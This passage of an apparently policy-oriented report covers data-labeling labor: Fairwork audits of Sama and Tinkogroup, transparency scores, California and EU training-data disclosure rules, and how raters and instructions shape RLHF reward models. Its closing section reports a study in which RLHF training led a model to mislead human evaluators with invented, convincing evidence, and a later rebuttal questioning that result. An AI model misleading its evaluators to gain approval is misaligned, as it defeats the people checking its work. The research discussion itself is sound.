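Fairwork's detailed assessments come closest to showing what happens when an outsider examines a labeling vendor. Its researchers read the company's policies, question managers and interview workers. They then send the company a provisional score and suggested changes, some of which it can make before the final result. Fairwork has assessed Sama twice (Fairwork, 2025), and its *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026) covers Tinkogroup, a small Estonian vendor whose workers are mostly in Ukraine.

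| | Sama, second assessment | Tinkogroup |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce assessed | Over 3,000 in Kenya, about 300 in Uganda | About 55 remote contractors |
| Workers consulted | 32 interviewed | 23 surveyed, 8 of them interviewed |
| How Fairwork reached them | Unions, worker groups, scholars and a public call | An invitation that the company sent out |
| Changed during the assessment | Compulsory meetings and corrections count as paid time; slightly higher minimum salaries; contract templates no longer allow unpaid extra hours | Rules on distressing material, with a right to refuse it; policy against harassment; no more 10 percent limit on annual raises |
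| Did not change | No permanent contracts; no pay while waiting for the next contract; no recognized union | Pay below a living wage; no paid leave; no written contract for the first two months |

One of Sama's changes removed wording similar to the clause on unpaid extra hours that Tighanimine and colleagues had found. Sama told Fairwork that it already paid for overtime in practice, although some workers described pressure to work overtime without pay.

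Both companies readily changed documents. Tinkogroup made 15 changes within months, but most were new policies or clearer contract terms. Its workers still earned about 17,000 hryvnias ($387) a month, twice Ukraine's minimum wage but below the estimated cost of a decent life in their cities. Sama raised its minimum monthly salary in Kenya by 2.3 percent, from 30,120 to 30,805 shillings (about $238), or roughly $1.22 an hour for a 45-hour week. Sama says it bases its salaries on a recognized living-wage method, but Fairwork found that Sama had left out the cost of feeding a worker's dependents.

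In 2023, Fairwork initially gave Sama 0 out of 10, then raised the score to 5 after Sama supplied more evidence and made 24 changes or promises. Part of that rise came from better evidence rather than better conditions. In 2025 the score fell to 3, and Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of its earlier promises. But Fairwork had also become stricter by then and no longer gave points for promises that hadn't yet led to improvements, so the lower score does not mean that working at Sama got worse.

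Some improvements at Sama lasted. It stopped using invasive screen-monitoring software in 2023 and now matches contract length to project length. But workers still described bullying and favoritism, and said they feared losing their next contract if they complained. Sama refused Fairwork access to its offices and would not approve a survey of all staff, so Fairwork had to rely more on unions and worker groups. This probably gave it a more critical sample than the one Tinkogroup's invitation produced.

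Vendors that volunteer for assessment are not typical. Sama advertises itself as an ethical employer and asked for its first assessment, so it had a reputation to protect. Tinkogroup accepted an invitation that a company with worse practices could have declined. Vendors identified under a disclosure law might do less, or hire lawyers to write their policies. Fairwork also told both companies exactly what to fix, much as Better Work advises clothing factories, so the changes can't be credited to publicity alone. Nobody has yet checked whether Tinkogroup follows its new rules.

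### Expert work

Not all data labeling is low-paid. AFP (2025) reported that most labelers live in low-wage countries, but that the industry was growing in America and Europe, where pay is usually much higher. As models improve, developers need people who can judge answers in mathematics, chemistry or less common languages. A pharmacist who writes grading criteria for a medical chatbot has more bargaining power than someone who draws boxes around cars in images, because she is harder to replace.

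But a good hourly rate doesn't guarantee a good income. The newsletter AI for Social Impact reports that Mercor, a vendor that recruits specialists, pays more than 30,000 contractors over $2 million a day in total, or about $67 each on average. If the typical rate were $80 an hour, that would be 50 minutes of work a day. Some contractors probably work full days while others sit idle, and many have other jobs. The average doesn't show how many wanted more hours.

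Reporters have found the same uncertainty in job adverts. In an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center, they analyzed thousands of postings by Mindrift, a platform that recruits highly skilled "AI tutors". They found many adverts but no promise of work, and concluded that such companies use their sign-ups to help win contracts from big technology firms. The adverts don't show what people who joined went on to earn.

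Outlier looks for educated workers too. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* opens with a man in Brighton who noticed its advert shortly before starting a PhD in literature. Ciraolo (2026), in *Sfruttati e sorvegliati*, an article for the Italian investigative outlet IrpiMedia, describes a report accusing Outlier of luring people with false promises of flexible, well-paid work. These are critics' accusations, and many experts may be content. The best-paid part of the industry is also one of the least studied, since there is no independent survey of specialist labelers here comparable to the American union's.

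Requiring developers to disclose average pay would therefore reveal little. A developer could hire 100 doctors at $150 an hour and 900 general raters at $2, and truthfully report an average of $16.80.

### When clients leave

Exposing working conditions can harm the workers it is meant to help if the client responds by taking its business elsewhere. Arends reported that Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies when Meta ended its contract. That number equals about a third of Sama's workforce in Kenya when Fairwork assessed the company in 2025.

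The order of events can't establish whether publicity drove Meta away. Sama had by then been through lawsuits and years of critical reporting, but Meta might have left because of price, quality or the end of a project, which would have led to the same redundancies. The replies Arends reported from the two companies addressed who was responsible for the workers, not why the contract ended.

Appen's workers had been training the Google model now called Gemini. According to Silva, Google announced the end of Appen's contract in 2024 and told the Guardian that it wanted to improve efficiency and would move the work to new suppliers. A year earlier, American raters on the project had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after complaining publicly and organizing with the Alphabet Workers Union. Google provided about 30 percent of Appen's revenue. Appen cut $13.5 million in costs and at least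 100 direct employees, but the number of freelance raters who lost work is unknown.

"Efficiency" could include avoiding a 45 percent wage increase, but it could also mean managing fewer vendors. Determining which would require evidence of Google's internal deliberations or a comparison with similar vendors whose workers had not organized. Google said the work would continue, so the raters' jobs may have gone to other people instead of disappearing.

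Large clients also leave vendors for reasons unrelated to working conditions. When Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI in 2025, Google reportedly left to keep Meta from learning Google's plans, and other customers followed. A month later, Scale AI announced that it would cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. If clients leave this readily over a business rivalry, some departures that follow bad publicity will inevitably be coincidental.

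Two or three well-known cases can't show how often data workers lose their jobs because of exposure, and cases where the client stayed and conditions improved attract less attention. Bisetti, She and Žaldokas found in import data that American buyers cut orders after a scandal at a supplier, though trade eventually resumed. Labeling may recover less easily, because projects are short and a client can send the next one to another country without moving equipment.

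Many workers act as though they will lose their jobs if they speak out. Silva cites media reports that workers improving Gemini through the vendor GlobalLogic lost their jobs in 2025 after raising concerns about pay and conditions. One man at Sama told Fairwork that he and his colleagues had tried to speak up but were afraid of being dismissed.

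## What AI developers now disclose about labeling

Most AI developers publish almost nothing about their data labeling, although they know which vendors they pay and could clear up much of this uncertainty. California and the EU now require summaries of training data, but neither requires developers to name their labeling vendors or report what data workers earn.

### Scores for voluntary disclosure

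The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest measure of what developers publish by choice. Researchers at Stanford and other American universities have compiled it since 2023. They ask 100 questions about each company's leading foundation model (a large general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots) and give one point for each adequate answer. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025 and apparently the latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13.

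Seven companies completed their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six, including those on Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. Companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

Three of the 100 questions in Stanford CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index concern data that people made for the model. The center's *Google Transparency Report* includes the scoring rules alongside Google's answers.

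| Indicator | Question | What earns the point |
|---|---|---|
| New human-generated data sources | Which "top-5 sources (by volume)" supplied the data that people made for the model? | The names of the sources, such as an in-house team or a vendor |
| Instructions for data generation | For each of these sources, "what instructions does the developer provide for data generation"? | The instructions that the developer gave the source |
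| Data laborer practices | For these sources, "how are laborers compensated, where are they located", and what protections do they have? | Pay in a currency, any country with at least 25 percent of the workers, and a description of the protections |

A company can earn all three points and still leave out much that a reader would want to know. In the hypothetical medical job, the American vendor shortened the developer's instructions before passing them on. The index requires only the developer's version, so an outsider wouldn't know what the rater in Nairobi read. A developer with raters spread evenly over five countries wouldn't have to name any of them. Twenty pharmacists who wrote the grading criteria for medical answers might have produced too little data to count among the largest sources.

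The researchers also give the labor point to a company that admits it doesn't know how its labelers work. If a contract forbids a company to reveal something, they generally give the point as long as the company says so. They score companies on openness, regardless of what the companies disclose. Their sample answer for the labor question describes a vendor that pays workers in Kenya 15,000 shillings a month, about half of Sama's minimum salary.

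These three questions belong to a group of twelve on how a company acquired its data. The average score on the group was 31 percent. The companies' totals show how five of them scored on the labeling questions and narrow the range of possible scores for the rest.

| Company | Points out of 12 on acquiring data | Possible points on the three labeling questions |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12 | 3 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | 2 or 3 |
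| Writer | 7 | 0 to 3 |
| Google | 4 | 0 |
| Meta | 4 | 0 to 2 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 0 to 3 |
| Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek | 2 each | 0 to 2 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0 | 0 |

The lower end of the range is more likely for some of these companies. SOMO reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which labeling services they used.

Google declined to name its sources of human-made data, saying that detailed information about training data would give attackers "a roadmap". On instructions and labor practices, it pointed to guidelines from Partnership on AI, which include paying all workers above the local living wage, but it did not disclose any wages, countries or vendors. Readers couldn't tell whether the guidelines applied to the Scale AI workers in the Philippines who, according to Silva, reported pay below the legal minimum, or whether anyone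 had checked.

Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions by saying the information was proprietary. Those answers are clear, but Anthropic gave the same reason for questions of very different sensitivity.

### What the averages can and can't tell

The average score on all 100 questions was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The three editions measured different things, so these changes don't necessarily reflect changes in how much developers disclosed.

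In 2023 the researchers relied on information companies had already made public, but in 2024 the companies submitted their own reports, often with new information. Some of the improvement on labor came from companies clarifying that they did not use human labor to create training data, which is useful to know but provides no information about working conditions. For 2025 the researchers made many questions stricter and left only nine of the 100 unchanged.

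According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74 percent the year before. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers wrote. This is partly because only the companies could supply some of the facts, but less transparent companies were probably also more likely to decline.

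Still, part of the decline was real. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower in 2025. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta lost its point for disclosing the instructions it gives to people who create data. It had published a long technical report on Llama 2 but none on Llama 4. No law required Meta to keep publishing the instructions.

IBM, by contrast, scored 95, the highest total in the index's history, and earned every point for data, labor and computing. A company can therefore answer all of these questions and stay in business. But IBM had less to lose than the largest developers. It estimated that one of its Granite models had cost $10 million to build, including $2 million for the later stages of training, where most human labeling takes place. A company with that budget may have few vendors to name, while Amazon would have to explain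 its relationships with 18 or more.

IBM's customers may explain its high score as much as its size does. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that these customers ask more questions because they take on some of the model's risks when they build it into their own products. Companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points on data, labor and computing as the others. But Amazon, which is also in this group, earned two points out of twelve on acquiring data.

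### A form for reporting on labeling

A developer that wants to report on labeling can use Partnership on AI's *Transparency Template* (2024), which contains questions about individual labeling projects and organization-wide policies.

Some disclosures concern the quality of the work. The developer describes how it will test its instructions and whether it will show workers examples of tasks done correctly and incorrectly. Other disclosures concern contact with workers, such as how often the developer communicates with them, how they can ask about the instructions or contest rejected work, and how the developer collects their opinions when a project ends.

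The questions about contact could reveal more about a supply chain than they seem to, because the developer in the hypothetical job would have to either report that the rater in Nairobi has no way to contact it or arrange one.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is the best-documented adopter of the guidelines behind the template. Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration* describes how a team there tested new materials with two research groups before introducing them across the organization. The materials included a checklist for good instructions, a table comparing vendors, a spreadsheet of living wages and an updated ethics review.

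These tools are for DeepMind's own staff, and adopting them doesn't commit the company to publishing a completed template. Google's answers to the index included neither the comparison of vendors nor the wages. But the tools suggest that DeepMind had collected some of the information the index covers, so Google's zeros on labeling more likely reflect a decision not to publish than a lack of information.

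### What California and the EU require

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) explains that the summary covers twelve categories, including the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned them, and whether they contain personal information, copyrighted works or synthetic data. For labeled datasets, developers must also disclose the types of labels, but not who applied them.

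A developer could thus comply by reporting that its data include "pairwise preference labels on model outputs", without disclosing that 3,000 people in four countries supplied them or that a vendor had discarded a tenth of their choices.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The obligation has applied since August 2, 2025, according to the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The AI Office has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026.

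The EU designed its public summary of training content mostly for authors, publishers and internet users. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the aim as helping people exercise their rights, especially over intellectual property and personal data. The form therefore has headings for public datasets, licensed works, other private datasets, web crawling, user data, synthetic data and other data, but none for labeling vendors, labeling instructions or data workers.

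A developer could report a vendor's ratings under private datasets or under the leftover category. Either way, it can avoid naming the vendor. The form requires developers to list private datasets only if they are already "publicly known", and a general description is enough for the rest.

The AI Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation that regulators, but not the public, can request. It covers where the training data came from and how the developer obtained and selected it, so an official could use it to ask about labeling. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the documentation must describe labeling procedures, which could help a regulator judge the quality of the labels. The documentation need not include the labelers' pay or contracts.

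A voluntary EU code of practice encourages companies to consider publishing some of the documentation they keep for regulators, but doesn't require them to publish any of it. Wan and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that signed the whole code, and Meta among those that signed none of it.

### What the developers filed

The filings confirm that people made some of the training data, and reveal little else about them.

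OpenAI's California summary lists human-labeled data alongside public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data and user data, according to Orr. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), an article on a payments news site, found that the early filings from OpenAI and Anthropic were broad. They closely followed the act's phrase "high-level summary" and left out details of particular datasets.

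In Europe, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family and reports that the later stages of training used instruction data, reinforcement learning data and "human-preference data". Under private datasets from third parties, Google lists educational materials, scientific reasoning and mathematics, and adds that none of these datasets is publicly known. Specialists at labeling vendors may have produced some of them, but they could equally be textbooks or exam papers.

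Under other sources, Google includes data it acquires or generates in the course of business "or directly from its workforce". It doesn't say whether its workforce means only its own employees or also includes the raters at GlobalLogic, who worked on Gemini for a vendor. The difference matters to a rater with a complaint, but the EU form doesn't require Google to clarify it.

Google dated this summary July 2, 2026, eight months after it released the model in Europe and one month before fines became possible. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines had some effect on Google's decision to publish, though perhaps not on how much it revealed.

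OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content* for its GPT-6 Astra model names Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, as a source. It describes its other public datasets by type, such as reference works and source code. Google's summary answers the same question on the same form but names no public datasets. Maynard, a blogger who has compared the summaries, says the form makes comparison possible, but companies' answers aren't always comparable.

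Anthropic says a little more about data workers than the forms require, though not in a legal filing. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 refers readers to the company's system cards, the long reports it publishes with each model. The card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 has a section headed "Crowd workers". In the equivalent passage for Claude 4, in 2025, the company wrote that it worked only with platforms that shared its belief in fair pay and safe workplaces, but it did not name the platforms or give a wage. The passage would still fit if another developer put its own name on it, which is the test for boilerplate.

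Meta and xAI have also filed EU summaries. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, collects these summaries and grades each from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness. In early December 2026, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed grades for 21 summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. All of them got a C or C+ for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness. Meta's three summaries each got a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while the summary for xAI's Grok 4.5 got a C for both.

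Pleias, a small developer, got an A+ on both counts for one of its summaries, so the form itself doesn't prevent a good answer. But the form has no heading for data workers, so a developer could probably earn an A+ without mentioning them.

By then, the Dublin group had found 80 summaries, but it could not find one for another 46 models that it believed needed one. The group calls its list of those 46 models preliminary, and it may have missed some published summaries. The list includes Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. More surprisingly, it also includes four of IBM's Granite models and two models from Writer, although IBM and Writer have the highest scores on the Stanford index. A company that answers researchers' questions fully may still miss a legal requirement, or may reasonably disagree that it applies.

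Companies may have hurried to publish their summaries once fines became possible. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* gives the count in early August. Four months later the group had graded 64 summaries and was working on 16 more, though new models account for some of the increase. The AI Office is investigating whether companies have complied. It can ask for a better description of the training data, but this form gives it no basis for demanding the name of a labeling vendor.

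### xAI's lawsuit against California

xAI has challenged AB 2013 in federal court. As Orr describes the case, the company argues that the act forces it to reveal trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, which limits the government's power to take property. It also argues that the act compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. A federal court in California ruled against xAI in March 2026. The company was appealing as of late October, and the act remains in force.

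The First Amendment argument resembles the one that weakened the conflict minerals rule. But California's act requires a summary of facts and, unlike that rule, doesn't make companies apply a damaging phrase to their own products, so the earlier ruling doesn't settle the matter.

A law requiring developers to name their labeling vendors would face both of xAI's arguments, perhaps in stronger form, because a developer can describe its web data in general terms but can't do the same with a vendor's name. If the appeals court accepted that even a high-level summary exposes trade secrets, a duty to list vendors would be hard to defend. A ruling for California would be less decisive, because the court might approve a vague summary without deciding how much detail a state can require.

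### From goals to required facts

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, argue that laws on training data fail in three ways. The laws require companies to disclose facts that don't serve lawmakers' goals, don't ensure that companies comply, and don't make disclosure likely to change anything. Klyman and Bommasani, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the Stanford index, which the paper criticizes for leaving unclear what each of its data indicators is meant to achieve.

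Under the paper's levels of disclosure, a developer describes the data at level 1 and gives access to them at level 2. The labeling examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What the developer provides | Example for labeling | Do AB 2013 or the EU summary require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Facts about the dataset | "Two million comparisons of chatbot answers" | Yes, in general terms |
| 1b | Facts about the data's supply chain | Vendors' names, contracts, raters' pay | Partly: how the developer collected or licensed data, but not vendors, contracts or workers |
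| 2a | A yes or no on whether a given item is in the data | Whether training used a particular rater's answers | No |
| 2b | A sample of the data, or the instructions for making them | 500 comparisons and the labeling instructions | No |
| 2c | All the data | Every comparison, with the raters' numbers | No |

Shen and colleagues use "specification gap" for the mismatch between a law's aims and the facts it requires developers to disclose. In their example, a novelist wants to know whether a developer trained on her book. AB 2013 requires the developer to disclose whether its datasets include copyrighted works, and nearly all do. To learn about her own book, she would need level 2a disclosure, which no current law requires.

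Neither law aims to protect data workers, though Shen and colleagues treat protecting them as a goal for future legislation. Detecting forced or child labor, or letting customers choose a model whose labelers earned fair pay, would require at least the facts at level 1b. Shen and colleagues recommend that lawmakers explicitly require detailed information about data work.

The levels also help separate the possible purposes of a labeling rule. A campaign for better working conditions could use vendors' names and wages, which are level 1b. An auditor checking a developer's claim that doctors taught its chatbot would need the labeling instructions and a sample of the doctors' answers, which are level 2b. A law that required only level 1b disclosure could therefore be nearly useless to that auditor, even if it gave a trade union everything it wanted.

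Even full access might not reveal how much the labels affected the model. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer can give some data more weight than others during training, and that no current law requires it to disclose this. For example, a developer could hire raters in 40 countries and describe them accurately, then train a model that mostly reflects the preferences of raters in two of those countries.

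### Getting companies to comply, and to tell the truth

The enforcement gap covers two separate failures. A company may not publish what the law requires, or it may publish something false.

California's AB 2013 is much weaker than the EU law at enforcing publication. It doesn't assign enforcement to any agency. Shen and colleagues expect the state's attorney general to rely on a general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. EU fines for breaking transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Private parties can sue in California, but only if the missing disclosure cost them money, which few data workers could prove.

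Disclosure may also cost a company more than silence. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books gives their authors evidence for a lawsuit. Reporting raters' wages could similarly help the raters claim unpaid overtime from a vendor, and perhaps from the developer itself. A $2,500 penalty is unlikely to outweigh that risk.

False statements are harder to deal with. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosure with American nutrition labels, which many people cite as a model. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested a random sample of products and found that 48 percent were mislabeled for vitamin A and C content. It later stopped this sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court orders over misleading labels.

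A developer's claims about what it pays raters are harder to verify than the vitamin content of juice, which a laboratory can measure. Nobody can find out what a rater earned by questioning the chatbot she helped train. Technical checks of training records may reveal something about the labels, but not about the labelers' contracts. Shen and colleagues therefore expect regulators to depend on complaints from workers and vendors. A complaint system would need to override confidentiality agreements like Sama's, because otherwise workers and vendors would risk a lawsuit by exposing a false report.

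The paper's remedies are conventional: give one agency clear responsibility, fund it properly and make penalties proportionate to the violation. These would do more to make developers publish summaries than to make the summaries accurate. A well-funded agency could quickly find a developer that had posted no summary, but to check what a labeler in Nairobi is paid, it would need payslips, interviews or a partner in Kenya.

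The third failure, which Shen and colleagues call the impact gap, is that accurate disclosure may not change what developers do or what the public understands. On this point they draw on the same research as the wider debate, including work by Fung and colleagues and by Ben-Shahar and Schneider. AB 2013 has been in force for less than a year, so there has been little time for a before-and-after study like Guoman She's of California's supply-chain act. AB 2013 also doesn't require developers to disclose wages or vendors' names, so it won't produce the records that a similar study of data labeling would need.

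### Contents without reasons

Orr makes a different objection, which would apply even if developers filled in every form honestly and in detail. A list of a dataset's contents doesn't explain why the developer included them, and people affected by a decision can't contest it without knowing the reasons.

Orr's main example is web data. Several developers run their own crawlers, programs that collect pages from the internet, but outsiders don't know how these crawlers find new pages or decide which to collect first. Earlier research on crawlers found that such choices can favor older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. A summary that lists "publicly available websites" leaves all of this out. Orr adds that outsiders know just as little about how companies acquire, label and evaluate their other datasets.

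If a developer disclosed that 300 doctors in Britain and India wrote 50,000 medical answers under a 40-page rulebook, that would be far more informative than any of the five developers' filings. But a patient group in Brazil still wouldn't know why the developer chose those two countries, why the rulebook favored caution over completeness, or whether any of the doctors objected.

Companies can write boilerplate about reasons even more easily than about facts. No outsider could disprove a reason such as "We selected experts from diverse backgrounds to ensure quality." Orr also notes that dataset documentation tends to turn a messy, improvised process into a tidy story afterward. A law that made developers give reasons for their choices might mainly produce more such stories.

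Records made during the labeling work would be better evidence. Dated versions of the labeling instructions would show when the rule on caution changed, and the raters' questions to the vendor would show which rules they found unclear. Many projects already have these documents, so a developer would have less opportunity to write them for an audience. But they would also reveal much more about the developer's methods than a summary does, and a company fighting AB 2013 in court is unlikely to hand them over voluntarily.

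Data workers have a more basic need to know which developer their work is for. Knowing this would help the rater in Nairobi more than knowing why the developer chose her vendor, but neither California nor the EU requires anyone to tell her the developer's name.

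## How labelers and their instructions affect a model

The Nairobi rater's pay and hours matter to a safety auditor only if they affect the ratings. The auditor wants to know whether a different rater, different instructions or more time would have made the model more or less safe. Researchers have tested most of these factors in experiments, mainly with models much smaller than today's chatbots.

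### From ratings to rewards

The reward model in RLHF gives each answer a number, called its reward. The gap between two rewards determines how often the reward model expects a rater to prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of answers A and B. If the rewards are equal, the formula gives 50 percent. Training fits the rewards to the raters' choices. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this formula to train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that led to ChatGPT.

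Suppose a user asks whether they can take ibuprofen, and raters choose between the answers "Ask a pharmacist first" and "Yes." One group of raters prefers the cautious answer 60 percent of the time, and another group prefers it 40 percent of the time.

| Who rates | Share of ratings for the cautious answer | Learned reward gap (rA − rB) |
|---|---|---|
| First group only | 60% | +0.41 |
| Second group only | 40% | −0.41 |
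| Half from each group | 50% | 0 |
| 80% first group, 20% second | 56% | +0.24 |

A gap of zero between two answers' rewards can mean that nobody cares which answer the model gives, or that two groups care and disagree. The rewards look the same in both cases, so an auditor who sees only the rewards can't tell which is true. According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), developers commonly assume that each label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. That assumption is false when a vendor recruits its raters in one city.

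Even a small gap between two answers' scores can change a model's behavior a great deal. Ouyang and colleagues penalized the model for moving away from its starting point. In the ideal case, training with such a penalty multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by exp(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model initially gave each answer half the time and β were 0.1, training on the 80/20 mix of raters would lead it to give the cautious answer 92 percent of the time, although only 56 percent of the ratings favored it. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, but it shifts the model in the same direction.

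### Who labels

The choice of raters matters only if different groups prefer different answers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected scores from 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who talked with 21 language models and rated the replies. The ranking of the models depended on who was scoring. One of the Llama models fell seven places when the researchers counted only participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa. Even the most popular model was the first choice of Americans only 45 percent of the time.

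The PRISM researchers also simulated panels of 100 people who chose one model for everybody. Compared with representative panels, panels of white Americans chose models that suited the US population as a whole at least as well but suited non-white Americans less well. A developer that reported only average satisfaction would miss this difference.

PRISM measured people's opinions of finished models, often on controversial topics. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained models on the ratings they collected. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to questions about gender. Men rated the answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did. The researchers trained seven open models on the ratings of one group at a time, and also varied the rating scale and the method for combining conflicting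 ratings.

| What the researchers varied | Comparison | Difference in the model's toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Who rated | Women instead of men | 3.5 points lower |
| Rating scale | Five levels instead of two | 4.4 points lower |
| Conflicting ratings | Every rating kept, instead of a majority vote | 8.4 points lower |
| Conflicting ratings | Every rating kept, instead of only unanimous ones | 20.3 points lower |

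The method of handling disagreement among raters mattered more than their gender. This may partly be because raters disagreed on 85 percent of the answers, so keeping only the unanimous ones left little data to train on. But averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, even though averaging, like a majority vote, leaves only one rating per answer. An AI model scored the toxicity and agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time.

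Raters within the same group also disagreed a lot. In Ali and colleagues' study, agreement within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Knowing that a rater is a woman or a conservative therefore doesn't help much in predicting how she will judge a particular answer.

Raters' backgrounds hardly matter on some subjects. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compared several collections of ratings and found that judgments of offensiveness and politeness varied strongly with raters' demographics, but that demographics had minimal influence in a collection about safety. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups and tested how well a reward model trained on four of them predicted the choices of the fifth. It predicted 69.6 percent of those choices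 correctly, compared with 72.4 percent for labelers whose ratings were in its training data. All the labelers came through the same two suppliers, so the test can't show what a rater from a very different background would have chosen.

An auditor worried that a chatbot might help users make explosives would learn little from a table of raters' ages and nationalities. The table would be more useful for judging how the chatbot talks about religion or politics. In both cases, the auditor should ask how the developer handled conflicting ratings.

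### What they are told

The same labeler can give opposite labels under different instructions. When a user asked InstructGPT for something potentially harmful, being helpful conflicted with being harmless. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". A conscientious labeler could therefore prefer the obliging answer during training and the refusal during evaluation, which would reverse the sign of the reward gap in the formula.

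An auditor would want to know about such a rule before almost anything else because it determined how the model learned to treat dangerous requests. A list of vendors would not reveal it. The instructions must also be dated. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) notes that OpenAI changed them during the project as it better understood what it wanted to measure.

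When instructions are vague, raters supply their own rules. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each rater can apply their own meaning consistently, so checking whether individual raters are consistent won't expose the problem. An auditor would have to read the instructions and ask some raters how they understood them.

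The choices a labeler is offered also act as instructions. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that preference datasets rarely let raters say they are indifferent between two answers. Without that option, a pharmacist who finds both answers equally dangerous must still pick one, and the reward model will learn that the chosen answer was better.

There is some evidence that clear labeling guidelines produce better reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports substantial gains on every benchmark when reward models learned from verified preferences collected under clear guidelines. When the training data mixed opposite preferences, the reward models tended to learn irrelevant features such as text formatting. But the verification may have helped as much as the guidelines did.

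A cleaner test would be to give two randomly chosen groups of raters the same answers but different instructions, then train a model on each group's ratings. None of these studies did that. The InstructGPT case shows that instructions can reverse a label, but not how much a given change in the instructions alters the finished model.

### How much time and information they have

A model trained on ratings from people in a hurry might learn to produce errors that they miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how such training affects people's ability to judge a model's answers. They gave 35 experienced readers a long passage, a question about it and a model's answer with a supporting argument. The readers had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right.

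After the model was trained with RLHF, readers approved its answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent in one version of the experiment and from 47 to 70 percent in another. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

The experiment can't show that raters need more time, because every reader had the same three minutes. In one version, the reward model had even learned from people who worked without a time limit.

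Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code and found a more likely cause. According to their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, neither reward model received the passage that the question was about. The model in training received only a short extract, which in 86 to 88 percent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model could therefore raise its reward by sounding convincing, but could seldom do so by answering correctly.

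Chandna and colleagues reran one version with the full passages, a newer model and some other changes. This time training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they shortened the passages again and kept the newer model, it learned little, but its accuracy did not fall, so missing text may not fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the part with human readers, and they accept that optimizing for people's approval can create a reason to mislead them.

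The dispute suggests that an auditor should find out what information raters and reward models were given, as well as how long raters had. A rater judging advice about ibuprofen without the patient's list of medicines can reward only an answer that sounds right. An auditor could discover that the list was missing from a screenshot of the task, but not from a stated time of three minutes per task. Chandna and colleagues discovered that passages were missing because Wen and colleagues had published their code. A one-page summary of the method would probably not have revealed the omission.

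### Inconsistent ratings

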